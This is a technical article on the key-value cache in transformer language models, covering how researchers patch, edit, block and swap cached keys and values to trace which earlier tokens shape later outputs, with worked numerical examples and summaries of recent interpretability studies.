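# Patching, editing and steering a language model's key-value cache

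## The key-value cache and ways to change it

A key-value cache stores the intermediate results that a language model builds up as it processes text. For every token (a word or a piece of a word), it holds two kinds of vector, keys and values, at every layer of the network, and the model reuses these vectors to compute each new token. Engineers introduced the cache to save computation, and researchers now also experiment on it. They copy parts of it from one run into another, delete parts, correct them or add a vector to them, and then examine the text that follows. Usually they want to know which parts of the earlier text affect what a model does next or what it reports about itself. Some want a way to control its behaviour that takes little computation.

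### From tokens to keys and values

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a vector. GPT-2-small, an old, small model that Pakniyat (2026) uses as a worked example in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2-small. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. A layer's contribution stays in the total for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

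Each layer has two parts. One is a small feed-forward network that works on every position separately. The other is attention, which moves information between positions, and it consists of several units working in parallel, the attention heads. At each position a head multiplies the normalised residual vector by three matrices, fixed since training, and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the current position with the keys of all positions up to and including that one. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value goes into the head's output. If queries and keys have $d$ numbers each, the score of position $j$ for the query at position $t$, and the output of the head there, are

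$$s_{tj}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{s_{ti}}}\,v_j .$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The sums stop at $t$ because a causal mask blocks attention to later positions. Most recent models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, but do not rotate the values. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

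A small example shows how keys affect the weights used to average the values. Suppose the cache holds three tokens, and a new token's query gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 1, 5 and 3, the head's output is their weighted average, 2.159. (A real head would also include the new token's own key and value.) The second token has the largest value, but its key gives it only about a quarter of the weight, so the output is much closer to 1 than to 5.

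### What the cache holds, and why nothing else gets through

The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in a single pass, called the prefill, and stores the keys and values from every layer in the cache. It then generates one token at a time. For each new token, it computes a query, a key and a value, adds the key and value to the cache, and attends over everything in the cache. It discards the query because no later position needs it. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 4B model stores 136 kilobytes per token, because each of its 34 layers stores four key and four value vectors of 256 numbers, at two bytes per number. In a conversation of 20 turns, the cache grew past 100 megabytes.

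Old cache entries are safe to keep because they never go out of date in ordinary use. Pakniyat proves this property, called causal prefix invariance: adding a token to the end of a text leaves the residual vectors of all earlier positions unchanged at every layer. The earlier positions start with the same vectors as before. In each layer, the mask gives the new token zero weight in their attention, and every other operation treats each position separately, so positions that enter a layer unchanged also leave it unchanged. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) changed a word in the middle of a prompt, such as the status of an order, and found that the keys and values of all later tokens changed, while those of earlier tokens deviated by exactly 0.0.

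The second half of Pakniyat's proof, which matters more for experiments, shows that the scores for the next token depend only on the cache and the newest token. Attention is the only operation that mixes positions, and it takes only keys and values from the past. That is why Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, describe the cache as the only route by which earlier positions influence later ones in a transformer. The one exception is the emitted tokens themselves. No layer computes keys or values from the last layer's output, which sets the probabilities of the next token and affects later computation only through the token the model then picks. Exchanging the cache while holding the text fixed therefore exchanges everything else that the past can contribute. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) applies this by giving two models a precomputed cache in place of the reference text it came from.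 Over 700 questions, results with the cache never diverged from results with the text, provided the chat formatting was right.

Qasim and colleagues show that the cache is redundant. Each key and value is a fixed function of the residual vector at the same position and layer, so the cache contains no additional information and a program can rebuild it exactly. Six models of up to 4 billion parameters produced the same 30 tokens with and without the cache when they always picked the most probable token. Later positions can still access past residual vectors only through keys and values. Editing the cache ends the redundancy, because an edited entry no longer matches the residual vector at its position. A system that rebuilt its cache from the residual stream would therefore erase the edit.

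Rounding can also make a model generate different text with the cache than without it. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models on school mathematics problems in 16-bit arithmetic, for up to 128 tokens, and the text differed every time. The two procedures add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding when there are so few bits. In 32-bit arithmetic the differences in tokens disappeared. Qasim and colleagues' proof of exactness doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the order of operations is unchanged. When a cache is edited, the unedited comparison run should go through the cache in the same way as the edited one, because otherwise some of the measured effect may be due to rounding.

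Many models depart from the textbook layout by using grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression…* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) swapped caches in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads per layer. Four heads therefore share each stored key, and no edit to the cache can change what one of them receives without also affecting the other three.

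Linear attention departs further from the standard cache, because each layer folds every token into a recurrent state of fixed size instead of keeping a separate entry for it. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models that Loos and Eberle studied, 24 of the 32 attention layers work this way. These layers use the state to carry information forward from earlier tokens. An experimenter can copy the whole state but cannot pick out the part that came from one token. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) covers such mixed designs, including models that store a compressed vector and derive keys and values from it when needed. Results about single cached entries do not carry over to these models without further work.

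### Editing the stream, editing the cache, blocking attention

Suppose a researcher suspects that one token early in a prompt drives a model's answer. She can change the residual stream at that token during prefill, change the token's stored keys and values after prefill, or leave the cache unchanged and block later tokens from attending to the early one.

An edit to one token's residual stream during prefill changes the cache for that token and all the text after it. The model computes keys and values from the residual stream, so the token's own entries change in every layer above the edit. Later tokens attend to those entries, which alters their residual vectors and therefore their own entries, starting one layer further up. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) use this effect deliberately in *Latent Introspection*. They add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to layers 21 to 42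 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processes the first turn of a conversation, whose wording is fixed in advance. They then remove the vector and ask the model whether anyone injected a concept. No steering is active during the question, so any sign of the injected concept in the answer must come from the cache.

Steering a chat model through its residual stream also alters the cache, though unintentionally, and every later turn reuses the altered entries. *Improving Activation Steering*, the project page for a 2026 paper by Kang and colleagues, calls this "KV-cache contamination" and attributes a loss of coherence that grows from turn to turn to it. In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) had the model reprocess the transcript from scratch at every turn to measure steering without the altered entries.

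An edit to the finished cache is much more contained. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed vector to stored keys and values just before generation starts. The paper explains that the network does not process stored entries any further, so one can change them at all layers without the change at one layer distorting the entries at the next. Once generation begins, the effect spreads. Each new token draws on the altered entries at each layer, and its own keys and values, which are now affected too, join the cache.

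The edit also does not change the downstream entries, which are the entries of later tokens that had already attended to the old version of the edited token. If the edit represents a change in the text, such as an order's status changing to "shipped", these become stale entries. The model keeps using them even though they were computed from the old text.

Blocking attention stops one position from using another position's cache entry. The entry stays in the cache unchanged, and positions outside the block can still use it. The researcher sets the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) stopped a model from attending to chosen earlier tokens at the token where it is about to state its confidence in an answer.

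In the toy case, suppose the edit raises the first token's value from 1 to 2. If she edits the finished cache, the output rises from 2.159 to 2.824, and the third token's value stays at 3. If she makes the edit during prefill, the third token attends to the changed first token, so its own value may change too. If that value rises to 5, with the scores held fixed for simplicity, the output is 3.004. Blocking the first token instead leaves every stored number unchanged, but the softmax redistributes that token's weight. The second and third tokens then have weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 4.462.

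These differences limit what each experiment can show. If editing a token's cache entries after prefill doesn't change the answer, the token may never have mattered, or later tokens may have taken up its content during prefill, so that the model now gets it from them. To distinguish these cases, the researcher also has to replace the downstream entries and see whether the answer changes. If an edit during prefill changes the answer, the edit mattered somewhere, but it also changed the whole remaining cache, so the researcher can't tell which entries carry the effect.

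Blocking can understate or overstate a link's importance. If a block has no effect, the information may simply have travelled through other tokens. Kumaran and colleagues found that cutting one direct link in a long prompt made no difference until they shortened the prompt and removed most of the tokens in between. When a block does have an effect, part of it might come from the redistributed weight, as in the toy case, so they compared it with the effect of blocking a neighbouring token that should not matter.

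The term "cache" causes confusion because in interpretability research "to cache" often just means to save an activation for later use. In the documentation of TransformerLens, an interpretability software library, *The Hook System* uses "caching" for reading a tensor as the model runs, and *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* describes a container for all the important activations of a run, most of which are not stored in a key-value cache. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) "caches" a layer's activations from an intact prompt and pastes them into a run on a damaged one. This is activation patching, which need not involve keys or values. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as saving activations in one run and overwriting them in another.

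Kumaran and colleagues use "cached" in yet another sense. Their "cached retrieval" hypothesis is that a model works out its confidence right after the answer and holds it at that position until the model is prompted for it. To test this, they steered, patched and swapped the residual stream at that position. The stored assessment can reach later tokens only through keys and values, so the results are relevant to the cache. But changing the stream at one layer alters that position's cache entries in every layer above, and then the entries of later tokens, so it is a much broader intervention than rewriting a single entry.

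## Swapping cached entries between two runs

The most direct test of a cached entry is cache patching, which replaces the entry with the matching one from a different run to see whether the output changes. The donor run supplies the entries and the recipient run receives them. If the recipient's output moves towards the donor's, the copied entries held some of what made the two runs differ.

### The procedure

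Cache patching is a variant of activation patching. It takes over the design that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, with two ordinary runs for comparison and a third that contains the patch. For a cache, the steps are:

1. Choose two runs that differ in one known respect, such as a name in the prompt or a small edit during prefill.
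2. Line up their positions, so that every entry goes into the same position it came from.
3. Prefill both prompts and keep both caches.
4. Overwrite the recipient's entries with the donor's at the chosen tokens and layers, and leave the rest alone.
5. Give the model the next token, let it continue, and compare the result with both unpatched runs.

The choice of runs decides what a swap can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A swap between these two can locate states that hold the landmark, but not whatever makes the model answer with a place, because both runs share that. A swap between the first prompt and its Italian translation would instead locate the states that hold the language.

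Zhang and Nanda advise against scrambling the first prompt with random noise instead of using a second prompt. In a factual-recall test on GPT-2 XL, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as substituting a similar word with the same number of tokens did. Noise also seems to break parts of the network that work normally on ordinary text. Substituting a word with the same number of tokens also keeps the positions in the two caches aligned.

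To score the result, researchers usually take two competing answers and compute the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This margin is positive when the model favours the first answer and negative when it favours the second. If $m$ is the margin, the recovery fraction is

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}}-m_{\text{recipient}}} .$$

The score is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when the patched run matches the donor. It is negative if the patch moves the result away from the donor's, and above 1 if the patch overshoots.

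Margins work better here than probabilities because the layers' contributions add up in the logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Counting changed answers is cruder still, since a large change in the margin may fall just short of changing the answer while a tiny one may change it.

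A margin can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model makes all answers more alike in probability, which moves the margin towards zero as a real transfer would. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports something similar in models that do hidden arithmetic while processing a row of meaningless dots. The experimenters swapped only the dots' cache entries within 500 pairs of addition problems. The donor's answer rose by hundreds of places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but most of the changes spoilt the recipient's answer without fully replacing it with the donor's. So the dots' entries affect the sum, but on this evidence they don't fully determine it.

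In the same experiments, swapping fewer positions helped narrow down which ones affect the answer. In a task with 50 dots, swapping the whole row raised the donor's answer from rank 88 to rank 18. Swapping just 12 positions, where the experimenters could often decode an intermediate value, produced 93% of that rise. Swapping the remaining 41 positions moved the answer by only 12 places.

### Sufficient and necessary entries

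Inserting the donor's entries into the recipient is a sufficiency test, which checks whether those entries are enough to produce the donor's behaviour, given everything else in the recipient. The opposite swap, putting the recipient's entries into the donor's cache, is a necessity test, which checks whether the donor's behaviour persists without its original entries.

Inserting a stored state and removing it can give different results. If a model needs two stored states to give an answer, inserting only one doesn't produce the answer, but removing either one prevents it. If either state is enough by itself, inserting one produces the answer, but removing one doesn't prevent it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* compares these cases to AND and OR gates, and warns that each direction of patching misses components that the other finds.

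*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) quantifies the second case with a simplified model, in which a patch reverses a decision exactly when its push is larger than the recipient's margin against the new answer. If a recipient is at −1 and a state pushes by 1.5, inserting that state gives +0.5 and flips the decision. A donor with two such states is at +2, so removing one leaves +0.5 and the decision stays the same. Either state is sufficient but neither is necessary, so a researcher who only removed states one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

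### Checks on the swap itself

A self-swap copies a run's entries onto themselves, so any change in the output means the code is doing something besides swapping. (Loos and Eberle describe an equivalent check for swaps between two models, where using one model as both source and target should change nothing.) Another check swaps entries at a position before the two runs diverge. Those entries are identical in both caches by causal prefix invariance, so any effect points to an error, such as copying from the wrong position.

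A full swap replaces every entry that differs between the runs. Since the next-token scores depend only on the cache and the newest token, a recipient with the donor's complete cache and the same newest token must behave like the donor. Success therefore confirms that the swap works and that no relevant state was left out, but only a partial swap can show where the model keeps a piece of information.

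*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) shows why these checks have to come first. Lorup used a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5 to build two caches from identical tokens, one token by token, as in normal generation, and the other in a single prefill. In 16-bit arithmetic the caches typically differed by about 1.2%, which changed 166 of 200 continuations and 49 of the final answers. The first token always agreed, and the texts typically diverged only after 88 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed (93 correct against 95), so accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the problem. In 32-bit arithmetic none of the 200 continuations changed.

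Copies built in the same way, by contrast, gave identical results every time, which is a good reason to build the donor's and recipient's caches alike. Lorup then swapped all 48 layers between the two kinds of cache. In every case where the continuations differed, 24 in one model and 43 in a later version of it, the text followed the donated cache in both directions. The argument above made this outcome almost certain, but the result rules out the possibility that overlooked state elsewhere in the software caused the difference.

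Some models have a second route for passing information forward, besides the cache. *SCIT* (2026) tested two small models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written words, with each model taking its last hidden vector as its next input where an ordinary model would take a token. Swapping cached values from the later layers produced the donor's answer in 97.8% of cases in CODI-GPT2, but in only 63.6% in Sim-CoT-GPT2. Swapping the hidden vector as well raised the figure for Sim-CoT-GPT2 to 99.2%. In control tests, random donors and donors that only partly matched the intended one produced the intended donor's answer in at most 3.3% of cases, so it is unlikely that just any change to the cache would have had the same effect.

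### A choice between 17 and 15

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used all of these controls in a study of how models pick numbers. The models are asked for an integer from 1 to 30. Any integer in that range is correct, so a change from one to another reflects a changed preference and not a mistake. Qwen3-4B replies 17 to the prompt "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]."

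Huang and Liu then edited one neuron in the feed-forward part of layer 29 (counting from 0), at the last position before the answer. Raising its activation from −9.86 to −8.04 changed the reply from 17 to 15. When they edited another neuron in that layer, scaling the edit to make an equally large change to the residual stream, the reply stayed at 17.

Qwen generates numbers one digit at a time, and both runs first generated "1". Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that digit. The two runs then had the same weights, text and newest token, but one generated "7" next and the other "5", so the difference must have come through the cache.

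The edit could change only the entries of a single position in layers 30 to 35. Layer 29 had already computed its keys and values when the edit took effect, and the causal mask prevents the edit from affecting earlier positions. The saved caches showed no other changes.

As their margin, Huang and Liu used the log-odds of 7 against 5 after the shared "1". Swapping all six layers reproduced the other run exactly, while self-swaps and swaps at the preceding position had no effect. They then swapped two layers at a time. Layers 32 and 33 had the largest effect:

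| Run | Entries in layers 32–33 | Margin of 7 over 5 | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | its own | +0.390 | 17 |
| Edited | its own | −0.030 | 15 |
| Unedited | from the edited run | +0.104 | 17 |
| Edited | from the unedited run | +0.257 | 17 |

The recovery fractions for the two swaps are

$$\frac{0.104-0.390}{-0.030-0.390}=\frac{-0.286}{-0.420}\approx 0.68,\qquad \frac{0.257-(-0.030)}{0.390-(-0.030)}=\frac{0.287}{0.420}\approx 0.68 .$$

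So these two layers account for about 68% of the edit's effect in either direction of the swap. Yet the swap restores 17 in the edited run and fails to produce 15 in the unedited one, because zero lies much closer to the edited run. The edited run is only 0.030 below zero, about 7% of the total distance of 0.420 between the runs, so any swap that recovers more than 7% brings back 17. A swap in the unedited run has to recover more than 93% to produce 15.

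Layers 30–31 and 34–35 had smaller effects, but each pair also restored 17, and neither produced 15. The replies alone therefore don't distinguish the three pairs of layers in either direction. The margins show that layers 32 and 33 contribute most and that the rest of the effect is spread over the other layers.

### How later layers use the altered entries

The altered entries affect the second digit when attention heads read them while processing the "1". Most of the effect of layers 32 and 33 came from their values. Restoring the values alone recovered about 54%, compared with about 14% for the keys. Huang and Liu therefore restored only the values in the edited run and recorded how each head's output changed. They then copied selected head outputs into the edited run without changing its cache.

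Head 26, one of the 32 heads in layer 33, raised the margin from −0.030 to +0.123 and brought back the reply 17. This increase was about 82% of the effect of all the layer's heads together, but only 36% of the edit's original effect. The other 31 heads together raised the margin to just +0.004, which also brought back 17, so here too the reply alone would not have shown the large difference in margin. Head 0, tested as a control, had almost no effect, but its output had changed by only 4.4% as much as head 26's, so this is a weak test of whether head 26 is special.

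Head 26 and the group of 31 changed the residual stream by nearly equal amounts, and their immediate contributions to the margin were also nearly equal, at 0.022 and 0.023. But by the end of the network, head 26 had moved the margin by 0.153, while the group had moved it by 0.034. The last two layers must have processed the two changes differently.

Huang and Liu suspected that the feed-forward parts of layers 34 and 35 caused the gap between the two effects. They repeated both replacements while holding those parts' outputs at the values they had in the edited run before any head was replaced. The gap shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025, so most of head 26's advantage depended on how these two layers responded to it. Both replacements still gave 17, with margins of +0.003 and +0.001.

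Layers 34 and 35 have no fixed roles in strengthening or weakening the effect. Huang and Liu calculated from saved activations that holding only layer 34 would have nearly doubled the effect of the 31 heads, from 0.034 to 0.062, while holding only layer 35 would have cut it to 0.010. In a second prompt, letting layer 34 respond strengthened the group's effect when layer 35 was free and weakened it when layer 35 was held. A recovery fraction therefore measures the combined effect of an entry and the later layers' response to it, so the same change in the cache may have a larger or smaller effect in another context.

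### Away from the tie

Huang and Liu found their prompt by looking for one where the edit changed the answer. They applied the edit to eighteen prompts, and it reduced the margin of 17 over 15 in all of them, by 0.284 on average. The preferred number changed only in this prompt, where the margin before the edit was 0.390. The median margin for the eighteen was 19.775, which makes 17 almost 400 million times as probable as 15, so a reduction of a few tenths can't change which number is preferred.

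They then tried a new wording, "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive.", with a 5% stronger edit. The margin of 7 over 5 fell from 10.93 to 10.57, which means 7 went from being about 56,000 times as probable as 5 to about 39,000 times. Head 26 again passed on part of the effect, about 28%. The edit still had an influence under the new wording, but it no longer changed the answer, and every reply was 17.

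A further screen of twelve wordings had strict entry rules, including that the model choose 17 unprompted. One wording qualified. The model chose a different number in eight of the others and gave no answer within 80 tokens in the remaining three. In the wording that qualified, holding the last two feed-forward parts again reduced the gap between head 26 and the other heads, from 0.147 to 0.010, and the reply stayed 17 throughout. This supports the account of the later layers in one more case. The test didn't repeat the search through the cache, and nobody has tested the pathway in the eleven wordings that failed.

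When two answers are nearly tied, a trivial change can decide the reply. Using the original prompt, Huang and Liu started from the edited run with its values restored, which produces the reply 17, and then restored the old outputs of all the heads in layer 33. The margin of 17 over 15 dropped to +0.014, so the reply was still 17. With a 5% stronger edit, the margin dropped to −0.005 and the reply became 15.

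*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) made the opposite choice. It restricted patching to questions where the chosen option led by at least 0.10 in probability, both before and after the attempt at persuasion, because switching to a different graphics processor could change a model's answer when two options were nearly tied. This protects against noise, but it also excludes the cases where a small influence would be easiest to see. Huang and Liu used 32-bit arithmetic and their repeated runs matched exactly, so rounding is unlikely to explain the switch they observed. The main limitation is that the switch was rare. Their experiment shows that changing the cache can change the rest of a number after an identical first digit, but not how often such a small edit would do so.

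In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave the multimodal model Gemma4-12B addition and subtraction problems with answers below 100. At the last prompt position in layer 43 of 48, they separated the residual stream directions that determine the next digit from 13 others that also encode the number. They then set up an edited state for one answer, such as 52, and replaced its values along those 13 directions with the values for another answer with the same first digit, such as 57.

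The first digit was unaffected. The experimenters fed the model that same digit in both cases and made no further edit. In 77.6% of 1,536 trials, the model's most probable second digit came from the other number. The average probability of the original second digit fell from 0.824 to 0.040. When the hidden directions came from an unrelated number with the same first digit, the target digit had a probability of only 0.020, so the effect depended on which number they encoded. Juan and colleagues found the same delayed influence in a second model, Ministral-3-14B. Because they did not select these trials for a near tie, their result is much better evidence than Huang and Liu's that models regularly carry a later digit forward in the cache.

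Both experiments create internal states that ordinary prompts may never produce. Partial cache swaps are especially prone to this because they combine layers from two different computations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of patching move a network outside its normal range of states. This is often harmless, but it can activate a pathway that stays inactive on natural inputs, in which case the patch shows what the model could do rather than what it normally does. Huang and Liu acknowledge that they have not tested whether their mixed states occur naturally.

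In one set of swaps, the difference between the runs was natural. The prompts contained an earlier number, either 17 or 23, and the experimenters exchanged that number's cached entries at all layers, with the first digit of the new answer fixed. They adapted the recovery fraction to whole probability distributions, scoring each swap as 1 minus the ratio of the patched run's distance from the donor to the recipient's distance from the donor. The swaps scored 0.753 and 0.903. In a related test with different earlier numbers, exchanging only the activation of the neuron from the main experiment scored about 0.001.

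A patch's score is not the share of the log-odds gap it closes. In Huang and Liu's example, a patch that moves the log-odds from −16 to −4, halfway to the donor's +8, scores only 0.065. Even so, an earlier number's cached entries carry most of the influence it normally has on the next choice. The neuron carries almost none of that influence, although it can push the model from 17 to 15.

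## Swapping keys and values separately

Most of the swaps described so far copied each donor entry whole, but its key and value have different effects. Copying only the donor's keys changes how much weight later tokens give to each position, while copying only the values changes what those tokens receive from each position. Some steering methods change only the values, which leaves the attention weights at that layer unchanged.

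The three cached tokens in the earlier example have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 1, 5 and 3. Suppose that in a donor run the second token has a value of 9 and a key that gives it a score of 3.

| Copied from the donor | Second token's score | Second token's value | Its weight | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5 | 0.245 | 2.159 | |
| Value | 1 | 9 | 0.245 | 3.138 | 0.979 |
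| Key | 3 | 5 | 0.705 | 3.892 | 1.733 |
| Both | 3 | 9 | 0.705 | 6.713 | 4.554 |

Copying the key and value together raises the output by 4.554, more than the 2.712 total from copying each separately. This is because the new key almost triples the attention weight on the new value.

### Why the shares need not add up

The output of an attention head is a sum of products, each a weight times a value. Call the recipient's weights and values $w_j$ and $v_j$, and those after both changes $w'_j$ and $v'_j$. Writing each new number as the old one plus its change, and multiplying out, gives

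$$\sum_j w'_jv'_j-\sum_j w_jv_j=\underbrace{\sum_j (w'_j-w_j)\,v_j}_{\text{keys alone}}+\underbrace{\sum_j w_j\,(v'_j-v_j)}_{\text{values alone}}+\underbrace{\sum_j (w'_j-w_j)(v'_j-v_j)}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

The last sum is the change in weight times the change in value. Only the second token's value changes in the example, so the interaction is (0.705 − 0.245) × 4, or about 1.84, which is the missing part of the gain.

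Swapping only the value produces 21% of the full change, and swapping only the key produces 38%. The remaining 40% or so is an interaction that appears only when both are swapped. The shares also depend on the direction of the swap. If a researcher starts with both donor halves in place, putting back the old value removes 62% of the change, and putting back the old key instead removes 79%. These two shares add up to about 140% because both include the interaction, while the first two add up to about 60% because neither includes it. The interaction can also be negative. This happens when the new key draws attention away from a position whose value has risen, and the separate effects then add up to more than the joint effect.

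Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026) derived this decomposition in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives* and tested it in two small Qwen models. They took 32 pairs of prompts for each of six combinations of model, layer and task, and replaced the keys, the values or both with the donor's at eight stretches of text per pair. They then predicted how much the joint swap would change the model's preference between two answers. In the worst case, the sum of the separate effects was off by 0.110 on average, and including the interaction reduced the error to 0.005. The error fell by a factor of more than nine in all six combinations.

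The decomposition is exact only for a single head with a fixed query, and later layers could add their own interactions. They added little in these tests, since the interaction calculated for the edited layer had a correlation of at least 0.997 with the one measured at the end of the network.

The interaction hardly matters for small edits. The separate effects shrink roughly in proportion to the edit's strength, but the interaction shrinks with the square of that strength, so at a tenth of the strength it falls to about a hundredth. This fits the number-choice study, where a slight edit gave 54% for values, 14% for keys, and 68%, their sum, for both. The interaction may not be small in a full swap between two different prompts.

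### A changed sum in models that reason without text

The clearest case for values comes from the Suffix Cache Interchange Test of August 2026, which gives *SCIT* its title. The models in this test reason in hidden vectors, so nobody can read their reasoning. The small models take six hidden steps before they answer, and each step adds entries to the cache after those of the prompt. These added entries are the suffix.

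In one recipient problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, so 13 are left. In the donor problem, 11 red and 8 blue balls are left after the gift, so the answer is 19. The experimenters copy part of the donor's cache into the recipient's and compare the probabilities of four candidate answers. The swap succeeds if 19 is the most probable of the four, which would happen about a quarter of the time by chance.

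In CODI-GPT2, which has 12 layers, replacing the suffix's values after the last hidden step succeeded every time, while replacing its keys always failed. The donor's keys raised the target answer's log-probability by 0.8, and its values raised it by 16.4, with or without the keys. Copying the current hidden vector without any cached entries also failed every time.

One step earlier, swapping in the donor's values alone succeeded in 75% of cases, but swapping in both keys and values succeeded in only 58%. The donor's keys had no effect by themselves but weakened the effect of its values, which is a negative interaction of the kind described above.

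Swapping values in layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) worked about as well as swapping them in all layers. Swapping only layers 8 and 9 succeeded in roughly 90% of cases, while swapping only layers 10 and 11 succeeded in at most 3%. Copying only the last position of the suffix succeeded in 20% of cases, and copying three or more positions in at least 98%. No single attention head was enough, but swapping the eight most influential heads in these layers succeeded in 97% of cases, compared with 2% for eight random ones.

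The values carry a problem's particular combination of numbers, whatever the wording, and not just the answer 19 for the model to copy. Donors with all the same numbers in a story about books or coins succeeded at least 99% of the time. Donors that reached 19 from other numbers succeeded in only 40% to 45% of cases, and donors that shared only the 11 remaining balls succeeded in 10% to 18%.

Multiple-choice scoring understates the damage from a poorly matched donor. When the model generated its answer freely after receiving values from a random problem, it gave the recipient's original answer only 2% of the time. About 84% of its answers were not among the candidates.

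The corruption test uses this damage to check whether a cache entry is necessary. The experimenters replaced the recipient's stored values with those of a random problem of the same type and checked whether the original answer still came first. When they replaced the values in layers 8 to 11, it came first in only 21% of 360 cases. It always came first when they replaced the keys in those layers or the values in the other layers. In the second small model, Sim-CoT-GPT2, the original answer survived in 61% of cases. *SCIT* required a drop of at least 50 percentage points to call an entry necessary, so only CODI-GPT2 met the threshold.

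The poor result for keys is partly due to the experiment's design. The donor's and recipient's problems differ only in their numbers, so the model may need to attend to the same positions in both. If so, swapping the keys would change very little, however important they are. Setting the suffix's keys to zero also removes what the two runs have in common. This reduced the survival of the original answer to 90%, while setting the values to zero reduced it to 42.5%. By this measure, the keys matter somewhat, but much less than the values.

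### Larger models and newly trained ones

The experimenters repeated the test on larger models that reason in the same way, this time swapping keys and values together. At 1 billion parameters, swapping the suffix's entries still produced the donor's answer to arithmetic problems every time. At 8 billion parameters, it never did, but swapping the prompt's entries worked every time. For the ball problems, it was enough to swap the entries for the clause with the starting numbers.

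In the 8B models, the hidden steps do not seem to store the sum. When the experimenters scored the candidate answers before the first hidden step, the right one already ranked first in all 32 problems. Setting the suffix to zero after the last step changed no answers, whereas setting the prompt's entries to zero left only 42% of the answers unchanged. The experiments do not show whether the model finishes the sum while processing the prompt or works it out at the end from the numbers stored in the prompt's entries.

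The task matters as well as the model's size. Even at 1 billion parameters, the prompt's entries determined the answer when the task was to look something up in a list. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could have filled the gap between the two sizes, but it performed near chance on the tasks, so a swap could not show how it solves them.

The result also depends on how the model was trained. Three more GPT-2 models trained in the style of CODI answered 94% to 99% of the problems correctly, but swapping the values of layers 8 and 9 transferred the answer in only 5% to 14% of cases, and swapping the values of all layers in 21% to 48%. Swapping the whole cache still worked in 87% to 91% of cases, but swapping only the suffix or only the prompt worked in at most 43%. The near-complete transfer through late values is therefore a finding about one trained network, and other networks can reach the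 same accuracy in a different way.

### Cases where the stored key matters

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*. They studied how a model that has processed "Anna Oslo" completes a later "Anna" with "Oslo". The content it needs is stored at "Oslo", but the later query is about "Anna". An earlier layer makes the match possible during prefill by carrying information about "Anna" to the next position, where it becomes part of the key for "Oslo".

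Cheng and colleagues disrupted this transfer, which reduced the margin by which the model preferred the right answer over a wrong one. They then restored a single vector, either the key or the value, at the position of "Oslo" in the attention layer that performs the retrieval. In Qwen3.5-4B, the disruption lowered the margin by 1.44. Restoring the key recovered 1.42 of this, and restoring the value recovered 0.03. Across their models, restoring the key recovered 83% to 100% of the loss, and restoring the value less than 3%. These were all hybrid models, in which recurrent or short-range layers prepare the key and a few full-attention layers use it. Those two roles may be less clearly separated in a standard transformer.

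The difference from *SCIT* comes from what the experimenters changed between runs. The disruption left the word "Oslo" in place and removed only the information about the word before it, so the value was still usable but the query no longer matched its key. In the ball problems, the model could attend to the same positions in both runs, but those positions held different numbers.

Swapping keys only redistributes attention weight among the values already in the recipient's cache. It can bring back "Oslo", whose value is still there, but it cannot supply a 19 that the recipient never computed.

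Swapping keys can cause recall errors as well as repair them. Cheng and colleagues trained a small model to recall which colour went with which adjective, and then to treat related adjectives as matches. Adding records that paired related adjectives with other colours made the model worse at recalling the original colour. Replacing the keys of these records with those of unrelated adjectives repaired the errors. Putting the conflicting keys into unrelated records caused the same kind of error in prompts that had worked before. Swapping the values had neither effect.

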